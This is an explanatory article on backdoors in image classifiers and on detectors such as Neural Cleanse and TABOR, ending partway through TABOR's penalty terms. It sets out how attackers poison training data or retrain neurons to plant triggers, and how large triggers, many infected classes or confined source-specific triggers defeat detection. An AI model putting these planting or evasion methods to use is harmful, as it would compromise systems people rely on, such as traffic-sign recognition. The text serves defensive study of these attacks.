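# Detecting trojans in neural networks with adversarial perturbations

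## Trojans, adversarial perturbations and how one can reveal the other

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose beforehand. For example, a traffic sign classifier with a trojan might label ordinary photographs correctly but label any sign with a small white square on it as a speed limit. The class that the trigger makes the network predict, here the speed limit, is called the target class. A self-driving car that relied on this classifier could mistake a stop sign with a white square for a speed limit and drive through the junction.

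In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a network much like this one to sort 32 by 32 pixel images into 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner, and the researchers chose the target class at random. With the square added, the network assigned 97.40% of test images to the target class, a share known as the attack success rate. It correctly classified 96.51% of clean images, which carry no trigger. A clean model, meaning one without a deliberately inserted trojan, reached 96.83% after the same training, or about 40 fewer mistakes over the 12,630 test images.

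Neural Cleanse, TABOR, ABS and STRIP, all published in 2019, look for trojans by perturbing a network's inputs or inner workings and observing how the output changes. They draw on earlier research on adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes that fool networks nobody has tampered with.

### How attackers plant a trojan

Training a large network takes more computing power than most businesses own, so many of them hire an outside firm to do it, or download a trained model and adapt it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that in either case a dishonest supplier can plant a trojan by poisoning the training data. The attacker copies a share of the training images, stamps the trigger on each copy, changes the copies' labels to the target class, and trains the network on the copies together with the original data. The network learns its ordinary task, but it also learns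 to assign images with the trigger to the target class, whatever else they show.

A trigger can be as small as a single bright pixel in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit. At least 99.9% of the digits with that pixel received the attacker's label, while the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. For American road signs, Gu and colleagues used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and trained the network to label stop signs with the square as speed limits. It did so for 90.3% of them. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. The trojan also survived retraining for another task. When they retrained a trojaned network from American to Swedish signs, as a user might, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

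Poisoning requires control of the training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, removed that requirement with a method that later papers simply call the Trojan Attack. (Its first author, Yingqi Liu, went on to lead the work on ABS, so the same researcher stands behind one of the best-known attacks and one of the best-known detectors.) The attack starts from a finished network and works on its neurons, the simple units that make up each layer and pass a number, their activation, to the next layer. It proceeds as follows:

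1. The attacker draws an outline for the trigger, for instance a company logo, and picks one or a few inner neurons that the pixels inside the outline can easily influence.
2. An optimiser adjusts those pixels until the chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. In the paper's example the activation goes from 0.1 to 10. The coloured-in logo is now the trigger.
3. Lacking the training data, the attacker makes substitutes. For a face-recognition network, an optimiser starts from an average of unrelated faces and alters it until the network assigns it to a given person with near-total confidence. The attacker repeats this for every person on the network's list. The results mostly look nothing like the people, but they do for retraining.
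4. The attacker retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. Each substitute image goes in twice, once plain with its proper label and once with the trigger and the target label.

The attack takes minutes to hours. Liu and colleagues tested it on five networks, for face recognition, speech recognition, age recognition, sentence sentiment and driving. They report that the trigger worked on 96.58% of the original data and that the attack added 2.35% to the test error on average.

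Accuracy on clean test data does not expose either kind of trojan. A buyer usually accepts a model if it labels enough held-out images correctly, and those images do not contain the trigger. The attack can still lower clean accuracy. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as their trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, although the average over all signs fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%. Wang and colleagues measured 77.2% for the original face network of the Trojan Attack and about 71% for its two trojaned versions. But a user who receives only the trojaned model cannot see such a drop without the original for comparison, and would probably attribute a few lost points to a hard task. Guessing the trigger is not practical either, because it can have any shape, colour, size and position, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP*.

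### Adversarial perturbations

Networks also fail on inputs that no one trained them to fail on. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by optimisation, that makes a model give a wrong output. An attacker usually calculates how a slight change in each pixel would affect the model's output, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely, and repeats until the label changes. The perturbation can be too small for a person to notice, and it is tailored to a single image. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in models that no one has tampered with, whereas a trojan is put there deliberately.

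Some perturbations fit almost every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single faint pattern, added to natural photographs, made the best networks of the day misclassify most of them. The same pattern often worked on other networks as well. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) sets out the condition that such a pattern has to meet. For a model $f$, images $x$ from a distribution $D$ and a perturbation $v$, it amounts to

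$$P_{x \sim D}\big(f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big) \ge \rho, \qquad \lVert v \rVert \le \eta .$$

The first part requires the perturbation to change the label on at least a share $\rho$ of images, and the second keeps its size below $\eta$. Whether a perturbation counts as universal therefore depends on $\rho$ and $\eta$, which the researcher picks, and with a large enough $\eta$ any network has a universal perturbation.

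Any wrong label satisfies the condition above, but an adversarial patch steers the model towards a class the attacker chooses. It completely replaces one small region of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. The method in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) produces patches that an attacker can print and place anywhere in a scene. In its best-known demonstration, a sticker on a table made an untampered classifier label the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence.

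### A trigger as a perturbation that someone trained in

Like the toaster sticker, the white square on the traffic sign is one fixed change that makes a model assign many different images to the same class. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats triggered images as a special kind of adversarial example in which all the images share one perturbation. But the attacker who made the sticker searched for a weakness that was already in the model, while the attacker who used the square chose the pattern first and then trained the model to respond to it.

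If a trigger is a universal perturbation, a defender can search for it with the tools that attackers use to find such perturbations, and needs no triggered image to start from. Wang and colleagues describe the trojan as a shortcut into the target class. Write $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ for the smallest change that, applied to any input at all, makes the model assign it to class $i$, and $|T|$ for the size of the trigger. If $t$ is the target class, then

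$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \;\le\; |T| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t} \delta_{\forall \to i}.$$

The first inequality holds almost by definition. The trigger is itself a change that takes every input to class $t$, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. The second inequality is an empirical assumption that attackers keep their triggers small and that moving every input to an ordinary class takes a much larger change. When this assumption holds, the target class stands out because it takes an unusually small change to reach.

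The argument also assumes that the trigger works on inputs of every class. An attacker can instead train the network so that the trigger works only on inputs from certain classes, which is called a source-specific trojan. There may then be no single small change that moves all inputs to the target class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would have more difficulty finding such trojans.

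The more general difficulty is that clean models have universal perturbations too. Wang and colleagues distinguish trojans from adversarial attacks partly by arguing that an adversarial change fits one image and fails on others, but this is not true of universal perturbations or patches. They mention both later, but treat them as outside the scope of the defence because they are attacks on uninfected models. They are harder to exclude when detecting trojans, because we don't know beforehand whether the model is infected. Guo and colleagues observe that a search for a trigger always returns a candidate, for any class of any network. The candidate is a false alarm if the model is clean, and even in a trojaned model it may be an unrelated pattern that happens to work rather than the real trigger.

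Some of these unrelated patterns are features that the network has correctly learned to associate with a class. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran a trigger search on the class "deer" of a network whose trojan targeted "airplane", and found a shape that probably depicts an antler. A strong enough hint of an antler makes the network classify many pictures as deer.

*Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the later version of the paper by Guo, Wang and colleagues, calls such patterns the triggers of naturally existing trojans. On their account, the Trojan Attack finds one of these and strengthens it through retraining, which makes natural and planted weaknesses hard to tell apart from the model alone. They still want a detector to report only the planted kind because, as they argue in the 2019 version, ordinary defensive training removes most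 natural trojans, and natural triggers work less reliably in the real world. A user who only wants a safe model may care less about where a weakness came from. The existence of a route into some class is no evidence of a trojan, so a detector has to judge whether the route is abnormally short or abnormally reliable compared with those in clean models.

### Scanning a model and checking an input

Researchers use "detection" for two different tasks. Neural Cleanse, TABOR and ABS scan a trained network, usually before deployment, to decide whether it contains a trojan. STRIP checks each image a model receives at run time to decide whether the image carries a trigger.

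A scan can spare the user from deploying a trojaned model, but it has to find traces of an unknown trigger. A run-time check may receive an input containing the real trigger, but only once the attack is under way. Run-time checks are the older idea, and *Neural Trojans* (Yuntao Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) had already proposed filtering out anomalous inputs. The ABS paper argues that such checks assume the user already knows the model has a trojan. That claim seems too strong for STRIP, which Gao and colleagues designed to run alongside any deployed model, clean or not. STRIP treats a triggered input as a sign that the model is probably trojaned.

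The four methods also require different things from the defender, but none needs the poisoned training data or an example that the defender knows contains the trigger.

| Method | What it judges | Access to the model | Data | What it perturbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A model | The trained network | A set of correctly labelled clean samples | Inputs, by optimisation |
| TABOR | A model | Output probabilities, according to Guo and colleagues | Clean samples | Inputs, by optimisation |
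| ABS | A model | The network's inner neurons as well as its outputs | One clean sample per class | Single neurons, then inputs by optimisation |
| STRIP | One input | Output probabilities only | A small set of clean samples and the live input | The live input, by blending it with other images |

The entry for TABOR needs a qualification because Guo and colleagues assume a user who sees the model's output probabilities but not its weights, the numbers that training sets. Searches of this kind normally follow gradients, which are usually computed by working backwards through the weights. A user with only the outputs would have to estimate the gradients from a great many queries.

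The last column shows that "adversarial" describes the group only loosely. The term fits Neural Cleanse and TABOR, which optimise a change to the input much as an attacker would. ABS first alters the activations of individual neurons to find those that can push the output towards one class, then optimises an input pattern to confirm that those neurons are compromised. STRIP involves no optimisation. It overlays other images on the incoming one and checks whether the predicted class changes, since a trigger tends to keep the prediction the same when it would change for an ordinary image.

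Each task has its own measures of error. For a scanner, the detection rate is the share of trojaned models that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Every model in such a test has to be trained, so these rates are often based on few models. Wang and colleagues first tested Neural Cleanse on six trojaned models and their clean counterparts. For a run-time check, the false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that it blocks, and the false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. Papers on STRIP shorten the false acceptance rate to FAR, which is easy to misread as "false alarm rate". Gao and colleagues choose the false rejection rate in advance, for example 1%, and report the resulting false acceptance rate. At 1%, a service that receives a million clean images a day would block 10,000 of them.

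## Neural Cleanse and the search for the smallest trigger

For each class, Neural Cleanse uses an optimiser to search for the smallest trigger that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. A statistical test then checks whether any of these triggers is much smaller than the rest. If one is, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model contains a trojan targeting the corresponding class. The small trigger also approximates the attacker's, which helps the defender remove the trojan.

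### Reconstructing a trigger for one class

Wang and colleagues describe every possible trigger by a mask and a pattern. The pattern, $\Delta$, is an image of the same dimensions as the input and contains the trigger's colours. The mask, $m$, assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the original colour the pattern replaces. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

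at each pixel. A pixel with $m=1$ takes the pattern's colour, a pixel with $m=0$ keeps its own, and a pixel with $m=0.5$ gets an even mixture. The white square in the corner of the traffic sign, for instance, has a mask of 1 on its 16 pixels and 0 everywhere else.

Earlier attacks used only masks of 0 and 1, so each pixel was either wholly inside the trigger or wholly outside it. The reconstruction also allows values in between so that the optimiser can change the mask in small steps.

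For a candidate class $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 \qquad \text{for } x \in X .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the candidate class for the altered image. It is close to 0 when this probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values, or 16 for the white square. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between a smaller mask and a more reliable trigger.

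The L1 norm of the mask depends on its strength as well as its area. A mask with value 0.1 on 160 pixels has the same norm as a mask with value 1 on 16 pixels, so the "size" of a reconstructed trigger is not always the number of pixels it covers.

No single value of $\lambda$ suits every class. If it is too low, the mask keeps pixels that the trigger does not need. If it is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger no longer works. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger moves more than 99% of the images into the candidate class. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, the part of the published code that reconstructs triggers, implements this with the following default settings:

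1. $\lambda$ starts at 0, so the optimiser first looks for any trigger that works, however large.
2. Once the trigger has worked on at least 99% of images for ten steps in a row, the program gives $\lambda$ a positive value and the mask begins to shrink.
3. From then on, $\lambda$ rises by a factor of 1.5 after ten steps in a row at or above 99%, and falls by a factor of about 1.8 after ten steps in a row below it.
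4. The program keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%. It stops early if $\lambda$ has moved both up and down and the best mask has shrunk by less than 1% in each of the last 20 steps.

As a result, the triggers for all classes work about equally well, so the defender can compare their sizes directly but cannot use their success rates to identify the trojan. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports results for trojaned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The success rates of the reconstructed triggers differed by only about half a percentage point between the target class and the others, while the mask sizes differed by 13,000 to 20,000. Neural Cleanse has no other signal for detecting a trojan that does not produce a small mask.

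The optimiser may also miss the smallest trigger because the problem has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. The measured size is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest trigger that works, and a search from a different starting point can return a different value.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues searched for triggers using the models' own training images, which a user who downloads a model usually does not have. They repeated the detection with half of the test images and reached the same verdict for every model. For one face-recognition model, half of the test set was 325 images of 65 people.

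### Comparing the classes

The size of one reconstructed trigger means little by itself. A norm of 60 corresponds to about 8% of the pixels in a 28 by 28 digit but only about 0.1% of those in a 224 by 224 photograph. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) point out in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* that the range of mask sizes depends on the image size, and that a defender without clean models for the same task can't easily work out a suitable threshold. Neural Cleanse avoids this problem by reconstructing a trigger for every class in the same model and checking whether any of them is an outlier.

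The check uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Let $s_i$ be the mask size for class $i$ and $\tilde s$ the median of all the sizes. The MAD is the median distance from that median, and the anomaly index of a class is its own distance divided by the scaled MAD:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j\,|s_j - \tilde s|, \qquad A_i = \frac{|s_i - \tilde s|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}} .$$

The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1.4826 is 1 divided by 0.6745. If the sizes are roughly normal, an anomaly index of 2 means two standard deviations from the median. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large triggers because these belong to classes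 that are hard to reach.

Suppose a model has ten classes and the search returns the mask sizes in the first row below. Their median is 79, halfway between 78 and 80.

| Mask size | 14 | 62 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 80 | 84 | 88 | 91 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 79 | 65 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 18 |

The sorted distances are 1, 1, 4, 5, 9, 9, 12, 17, 18 and 65, so their median is 9. The smallest trigger has an anomaly index of 65 / (1.4826 × 9), or about 4.9, so the test flags its class. The next smallest trigger, at 62, has an index of about 1.3, so the test does not flag its class.

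The mean and standard deviation would give a weaker signal because the outlier affects both, while a single extreme value barely changes the median and the MAD. In this example, the outlier lowers the mean to 73.9 and raises the standard deviation to 23.4, so the smallest trigger is only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean.

The median and the median distance from it do change when many values are extreme. Suppose an attacker has planted trojans for five of the ten classes, and the mask sizes are 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 80, 84, 88, 91 and 97. The median is 50, between the two groups. All ten sizes are between 30 and 47 away from it, the median distance is 34.5, and the index of the smallest trigger is 36 / (1.4826 × 34.5), or about 0.7. The test flags nothing, even though the five small triggers are obvious from the list. The test therefore works only if most classes are uninfected. Wang and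 colleagues assume this because an attacker who planted many trojans in one model would risk detection.

The test also needs enough classes to establish a typical mask size. With two classes it can never flag anything, because the median is halfway between the two sizes and both are equally far from it. The index is then always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, even if one mask is a hundred times larger than the other. Many real tasks have two classes, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease or whether a review is positive. Xiang and colleagues say that accuracy also suffers when there are more than two classes but only a few.

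Their own solution is to judge each class separately. They find the smallest change that makes the model mislabel one image from the class, then test whether the same change works on other images of that class. It usually fails on them in a clean model, but in a trojaned model it is often close to the trigger and so works on most of them. They show that one half is a suitable threshold for the share of images on which the change works, whatever the task, so there is no need to compare classes.

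### The experiments of 2019

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six trojaned models. They made four by poisoning the training data as in BadNets, with a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. These four recognised handwritten digits, German traffic signs, and faces from the YouTube Face and PubFig collections. The other two were face-recognition models Liu and colleagues produced with the Trojan Attack. One was triggered by a square and the other by a watermark made of text and a symbol, each covering about 7% of the image.

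All six trojaned models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had one below 2, where a model's index is that of the class with the smallest trigger. There were only five different clean models, because the two Trojan Attack models come from the same original network. Even if all these models were random samples of what a user might meet, six detections out of six would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, and zero false alarms out of five would be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 45% (one-sided 95% limits). The experiments show that the method can work on several kinds of task, but they include too few models to establish how often it fails.

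The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the attackers' own. Each moved more than 97.5% of images into the target class. They were also smaller, in some cases by a large factor:

| Model | Classes | Size of original trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger | Overlap in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
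| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

The last column compares what the two triggers do inside the network. For each trigger, Wang and colleagues listed the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most. They divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one, so a value of 1 means the lists are identical.

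In the four poisoned models, the reconstructed trigger appears in the same corner as the white square and activates many of the same neurons, though some pixels are missing and others are not white. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. The model may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour during training, and the penalty on the mask removes any pixel that isn't needed for the trigger to work.

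For the Trojan Attack models, the reconstructed triggers are 11 and 6 times smaller than the originals, appear in a different part of the image and share few of the important neurons. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining a network around a few chosen neurons also affects other neurons, so a wide range of patterns can activate the trojan. The optimiser returns the smallest of these patterns, regardless of which one the attacker used.

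The test can therefore succeed even when the attacker's trigger is large. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) reports the same for a related detector that searches for patterns added to the whole image. The detector reconstructs the pattern with the smallest norm that achieves the required success rate, even if the attacker's pattern is much larger. A large trigger goes undetected only if the model has learned to require most of it.

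The number of classes largely determines how long the scan takes. For YouTube Face, with 1,283 people, each class took 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, and the full scan took 5.2 hours. For the Trojan Attack models, a full scan could take up to 17 days. The optimiser finds a rough solution within a few iterations and spends the rest refining it, so Wang and colleagues shortened the scan by completing the search for only some of the classes. They first ran the search on all classes together, ranked them by mask size after every iteration, and stopped when more than 50 of the 100 classes with the smallest masks had stayed on the list from one iteration to the next for ten iterations. They then completed the search for those 100 classes and for another 100 chosen at random, which they used to estimate the ordinary spread of mask sizes.

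This took 1.3 hours for YouTube Face. The anomaly index of the target class was 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full scan, and the test wrongly flagged 9 clean classes, down from 23.

### How often the test flags clean classes

Those 23 classes all belonged to the trojaned YouTube Face model, where the test also correctly flagged the target. It wrongly flagged one more class in the Trojan Attack model with the square. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem in practice. The flagged classes are easier to reach than the others, so the user benefits from the warning, and repairing them as well lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Their view is reasonable if the model has a trojan, but in a clean model a single wrongly flagged class causes a false alarm, which may lead the user to reject a good model.

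Wang and colleagues write that a class with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and that a model with an index above 3 has a more than 99.7% probability of being infected. These percentages actually measure how often an ordinary class would stay below each threshold. About 95% of the values in a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the middle, so an ordinary class would exceed an index of 2 in slightly less than 5% of cases. The probability that a flagged model has a trojan also depends on how common trojans are and how many classes the defender has tested.

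The test may be more likely to flag a clean class by chance when a model has more classes. If the mask sizes of clean classes were normally distributed and independent, 2.3% of them would be small enough to flag, or about 29 of the 1,283 classes in YouTube Face. The probability of flagging at least one class in a clean model would be 21% with ten classes and $1 - 0.977^{43}$, or 63%, with 43 classes. These figures are calculated from the assumed distribution, not measured.

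The 23 wrongly flagged classes are not far from the predicted 29, but the assumption fails elsewhere. The test flagged no classes in the clean version of the YouTube Face model, which would be practically impossible if the mask sizes were normal and independent. Wang and colleagues note that the sizes cannot be negative and that their distribution is lopsided. If the distribution has a long tail of large masks and a short tail of small ones, few clean classes will reach the threshold. But a few classes that are naturally easy to reach would produce more false alarms than the calculation predicts.

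Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) found both kinds of departure when they retested Neural Cleanse in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They trained ten clean models on each of three image datasets and ran Neural Cleanse five times on every model, with its original settings and ten images per class.

| Image collection | Classes | False alarm rate measured | Rate if sizes were normal and independent |
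|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 28% | 21% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 38% | 63% |
| TinyImageNet (part of it) | 40 | 90% | 60% |

The two collections with about 40 classes have very different false alarm rates, so the number of classes is not the main influence. Yang and colleagues explain that some classes have such distinctive features, like the deer's antlers, that a small trigger can make even a clean model assign other images to them. The rates come from only ten models per collection, and using so few images may have made the results worse than Wang and colleagues would have obtained with full training sets. Even so, a false alarm rate of 90% is much higher than one would expect from the 2019 experiments.

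A defender can at least correct for the number of classes. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) does so for a related detector. It fits a distribution to the results for the other classes and calculates a p-value for each class, the probability of so extreme a result if there were no trojan. For $K$ classes with a smallest p-value of $p_{\min}$, the p-value for the whole model is

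$$p = 1 - (1 - p_{\min})^K .$$

This is the probability that the smallest of $K$ p-values would be as low as $p_{\min}$ by chance. Under the normal assumption, keeping the false alarm rate at 5% would require an anomaly index threshold of about 3.0 for a model with 43 classes and about 3.94 for one with 1,283. The trojaned YouTube Face model, with an index of 3.91, would then have narrowly passed as clean. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms only at the expense of missing more trojans, and it doesn't address classes that are naturally easy to reach.

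### Attacks that weaken the test

Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method, but unusual trigger patterns made little difference. When they replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, Neural Cleanse still detected the trojan in all four models they had poisoned. Triangle and checkerboard triggers did not evade detection on traffic signs either.

A larger trigger can hide the trojan. On traffic signs, the white square remained detectable up to 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. Beyond that, the mask of the target class was as large as those of the clean classes. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. With more classes, moving every image into a clean class usually takes a larger change, so a larger trigger can still be detected. They add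 that people notice large triggers more easily, but this protects only systems whose inputs someone looks at. Trigger size was also one of the TABOR paper's main criticisms of the method.

Another option for the attacker is to infect many classes, each with a trigger of its own. In the worked example above, the test would still catch four small triggers out of ten, with an index of about 2.9, and fails at five. Real models reach the limit sooner because their mask sizes are less tidy:

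| Task | Most infected classes the test could handle | Share of all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 30% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 18.6% |
| YouTube Face | 375 | 29.2% |
| PubFig | 24 | 36.9% |

The models for digits, traffic signs and PubFig could learn a separate trigger for every class without losing accuracy on clean images. The triggers became less effective only in the YouTube Face model, once they targeted more than 15.6% of the classes. Neural Cleanse could still reconstruct the triggers in these models. In the traffic sign model, every infected class had a smaller mask than every clean one, and the reconstructed triggers resembled the originals, so a person who looked at them could have recognised the attack that the outlier test missed.

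An attacker can also train a model to respond to several triggers for the same target class. Wang and colleagues did this with the traffic sign model, using nine white squares placed in the four corners, at the four edges and in the centre. Neural Cleanse can still detect the trojan, because one small trigger is enough to flag the class. But the search returns only one of the nine triggers, and removing it leaves a model that still responds to others. After three rounds of detection and removal, each of the nine triggers worked on less than 5% of images.

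For source-specific trojans, which work only on images from certain classes, Wang and colleagues propose searching for the smallest trigger for each pair of source and target classes, then comparing the triggers' sizes. They tried this on one digit model with a trojan for a single pair, and it worked. The running time grows with the square of the number of classes. A model with 43 classes has 1,806 pairs, and YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million. Searching all the YouTube Face pairs at 14.6 seconds each would take about nine months on one processor. Wang and colleagues say a divide-and-conquer search could be much faster, but they did not test it.

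The standard search finds many source-specific trojans because the attacker often fails to confine the trigger to the chosen class. Yang and colleagues poisoned images from a single CIFAR-10 class with a small patch. The trained models also classified 54% of patched images from the other classes as the target, and Neural Cleanse identified the trojan and its target in 94% of runs. The attacker can reduce this leakage by adding the patch to some images of the other classes and leaving their labels correct, which trains the model to ignore the trigger there. This lowered the leakage to 25% and detection to 48%. With a one-pixel trigger, it lowered the leakage from 36% to 4% and detection from 78% to 10%. The standard version of Neural Cleanse thus misses carefully made source-specific trojans most of the time, and the pairwise version is too slow for models with many classes.

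### Removing the trojan by unlearning

If the test flags a class, the reconstructed trigger can help repair the model. Wang and colleagues take a clean sample, usually a tenth of the training data, and add the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of its images without changing their labels. They then train the model on the sample for one pass. Because a stop sign with the white square is still labeled "stop sign", the model learns to ignore the square. They call this unlearning. The table shows the share of images that the attacker's original trigger moved into the target class before the repair, after it, and, for comparison, after the same training without any triggers.

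| Model | Before | After unlearning | After training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Retraining the four poisoned models on clean images alone leaves the trojan almost intact, so removing it clearly depends on the reconstructed trigger. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, for traffic signs. The Trojan Attack models lose most or all of their trojan in ordinary retraining. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack depending on a few neurons, which a little clean data is enough to reset.

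Removing neurons is quicker than retraining but depends more on how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the real one. In the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked on 87.3% of images, so a defender who had only the reconstruction would have believed the model was nearly safe.

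Unlearning also requires more data than detection. The scan worked with a few hundred test images, but the repair used a tenth of the original training data. For PubFig, which had only 5,850 training images, it used all of them. A user who downloaded a finished model would have to collect and label similar images. Wang and colleagues report that the amount of data has little effect on the result, which suggests a smaller set may be enough.

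## TABOR and the problem of false triggers

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger for every class, whether or not anyone planted one, and relies on mask size alone to pick out the planted trigger. Guo and colleagues argue that size is too weak a signal. Their detector, TABOR, adds penalties that steer the search away from implausible triggers, then scores the results on other properties as well as size. They released a preprint in 2019 and published a substantially different version at ICDM, a data-mining conference, in 2020.

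### Why the search always returns something

If an optimisation problem is convex, its surface is shaped like a bowl, and an optimiser that keeps moving downhill reaches the best solution. The trigger search is not convex, so the optimiser stops in one of many local minima. It therefore always returns a candidate trigger, even for a clean model or the uninfected classes of a trojaned one, where ideally it would find nothing.

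Guo and colleagues call a trigger reconstructed from a clean model a false alarm. They call a trigger reconstructed from a trojaned model incorrect if it leads to a class that the attacker did not target, or if it leads to the target class but hardly overlaps the attacker's trigger. The false alarm rate counts clean models rather than triggers. A false alarm in their sense causes a wrong verdict only if the outlier test flags its class.

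For the 2019 preprint, they trained one clean and one trojaned traffic sign classifier, ran the search on both and found four types of unwanted trigger:

- Scattered triggers consist of pixels spread across the image.
- Overly large triggers cover much of the image and usually miss the real trigger.
- Blocking triggers are compact and of a plausible size, but they cover the traffic sign itself.
- Overlaying triggers cover the real trigger and extra pixels around it. They lead to the right verdict but give a poor picture of what the attacker used.

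Some of the scattered and overly large triggers fooled the model when Guo and colleagues added them to clean images, so they regard these as natural trojans, like the deer's antlers. The formula they give for this search has no size penalty, which may partly explain the large masks.

When the clean classes have large masks, a small mask for the target class stands out more clearly, so large false triggers do not necessarily mislead Neural Cleanse. The errors come from compact triggers in clean classes and from searches that end in a large mask for the target class. In the 2020 version, Guo and colleagues explain the errors in much the same way, saying that real and false triggers can end up with similar sizes.

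### The four penalties of the 2019 preprint

TABOR starts from the objective of Neural Cleanse, with mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$, and replaces the size penalty with four terms:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4 .$$

**Overly large triggers.** The first term penalises the size of the mask and any colour in the pattern that the mask leaves unused:

$$R_1 = \lambda_1 E(m) + \lambda_2 E(\Delta'), \qquad \Delta' = (1-m)\,\Delta .$$

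$E$ is the elastic net, the sum of the L1 norm and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The L2 norm alone would favour faint, spread-out masks. A mask with value 1 on 16 pixels has an elastic net of 16 + 4 = 20, while one with value 0.1 on 160 pixels has about 16 + 1.3 = 17.3. The penalty on $\Delta'$ counteracts this preference. If the pattern is white (value 1), each pixel of the faint mask leaves 0.9 of its colour unused, while each pixel of the solid mask leaves none.

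**Scattered triggers.** The second term penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_2 = \lambda_3 s(m) + \lambda_4 s(\Delta'), \qquad s(m) = \sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j})^2 .$$

A 4 by 4 square in the corner of an image has $s = 8$, because only two of its sides border unmasked pixels. Sixteen isolated pixels have $s = 64$, although both masks have an L1 norm of 16. The measure also slightly favours corners, since the same square in the middle of the image borders unmasked pixels on all four sides and has $s = 16$.

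**Blocking triggers.** The third term removes the masked region from the image by setting its pixels to zero, and checks whether the model still recognises the true class, $y$:

$$R_3 = \lambda_5\, \ell\big(y, f((1-m)\,x)\big) .$$

A mask that covers the number on a speed limit sign gets a high penalty because the model can no longer classify the sign, while a mask that covers a corner of the background gets a low one.

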